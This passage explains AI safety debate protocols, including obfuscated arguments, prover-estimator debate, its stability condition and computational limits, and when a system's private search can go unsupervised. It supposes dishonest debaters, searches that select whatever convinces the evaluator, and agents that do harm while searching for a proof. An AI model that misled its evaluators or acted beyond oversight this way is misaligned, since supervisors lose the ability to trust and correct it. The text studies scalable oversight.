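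Honest arguments are often long too, because the person making them can't use the concepts that made the answer obvious to her. Barnes and Christiano noted that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident of far more things than she could prove to a layperson step by step. When they wrote out one honest physics argument as a tree of claims, they had about 30 claims before the tree was half complete. If an argument has 60 steps that all have to be right, and a judge is independently 99% sure of each, she should be only about 55% sure of the whole argument.

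So the objection to factored cognition still applies after the search is over. A system may reach a true answer through concepts and heuristics that it can't put into words, and then have to justify the answer with a long argument that it didn't use and can't fully check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could judge may be too long to write, even when a version that another AI system could judge is short. Boolos's inference shows how extreme the difference in length can be when one side has a definition that the other lacks.

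### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a form of debate that avoids the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument, which may be extremely long. A newer protocol keeps the recursive splitting but changes the critic's job. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the two sides proceed as follows:

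1. The prover states a conclusion and splits it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains if she is right about the direction of an error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the error's size. Suppose she claims that a product of two large primes is itself prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance.

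The prover doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she has a 0.9 chance of gaining 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Since she can't show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, he defeats the argument without finding the error in it.

The same tactic can defeat a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. The estimator can still say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives the conclusion a probability of zero, although his probability for each subclaim is wrong by only 0.1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε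 of being wrong.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. But suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

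Under this condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if she can also answer every subquestion in her decomposition. They also proved that an estimator with a limited amount of extra computation can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest prover, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments, but for a supervisor this is a safer failure than accepting false ones.

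The limit on the estimator's extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for a split into q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into a few parts. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with each level of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, which is a weak training signal when the final round can give a reward of up to 1.

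An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models acted as debaters and judges in other forms of debate, and accuracy improved somewhat. Those experiments don't test whether real arguments are stable, or whether a trained estimator would give the probabilities that the theorem needs.

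If prover–estimator debate works as intended, it stops a dishonest prover from winning with a bad decomposition. An honest prover still has to find a stable decomposition into questions she can answer. She can look for it after she knows the answer, which should often be easier. But a system that just has a good sense of which research plan will succeed may know the answer and still have no such decomposition.

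### Where the search can stay private

A supervisor can safely ignore how a system found a result when people can state everything they need from the result before seeing it and can reliably test for all of it. This is true of a number's factors, of formal proofs, and of programs whose users care only about properties they can state and verify. In these cases supervision doesn't require a tree of workers, so the only reason to use one would be to find answers faster.

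Checking a proof covers only the result. An agent that runs code or sends messages while looking for a proof can do harm along the way, and a correct proof is no evidence that it didn't. The supervisor still has to restrict or watch what the agent does, even if nobody needs to follow its reasoning.

A private search is riskier when the test covers only part of what people want. Fresh tests may be enough if failure does little harm and shows up quickly. For instance, a laboratory can try a new training method on a small model and discard it if the model gets worse. It can't do the same with a plan for controlling a much more capable system if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

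A search that selects whatever convinces the evaluator is dangerous for plans like that, and TASTE suggests that the evaluators are easy to mislead. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. People could accept only kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find errors, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned without checking each conclusion. A long record of correct predictions would be some reason for trust, but only on questions similar to those in the record, and a plan that depends on a new insight may not resemble any of them.
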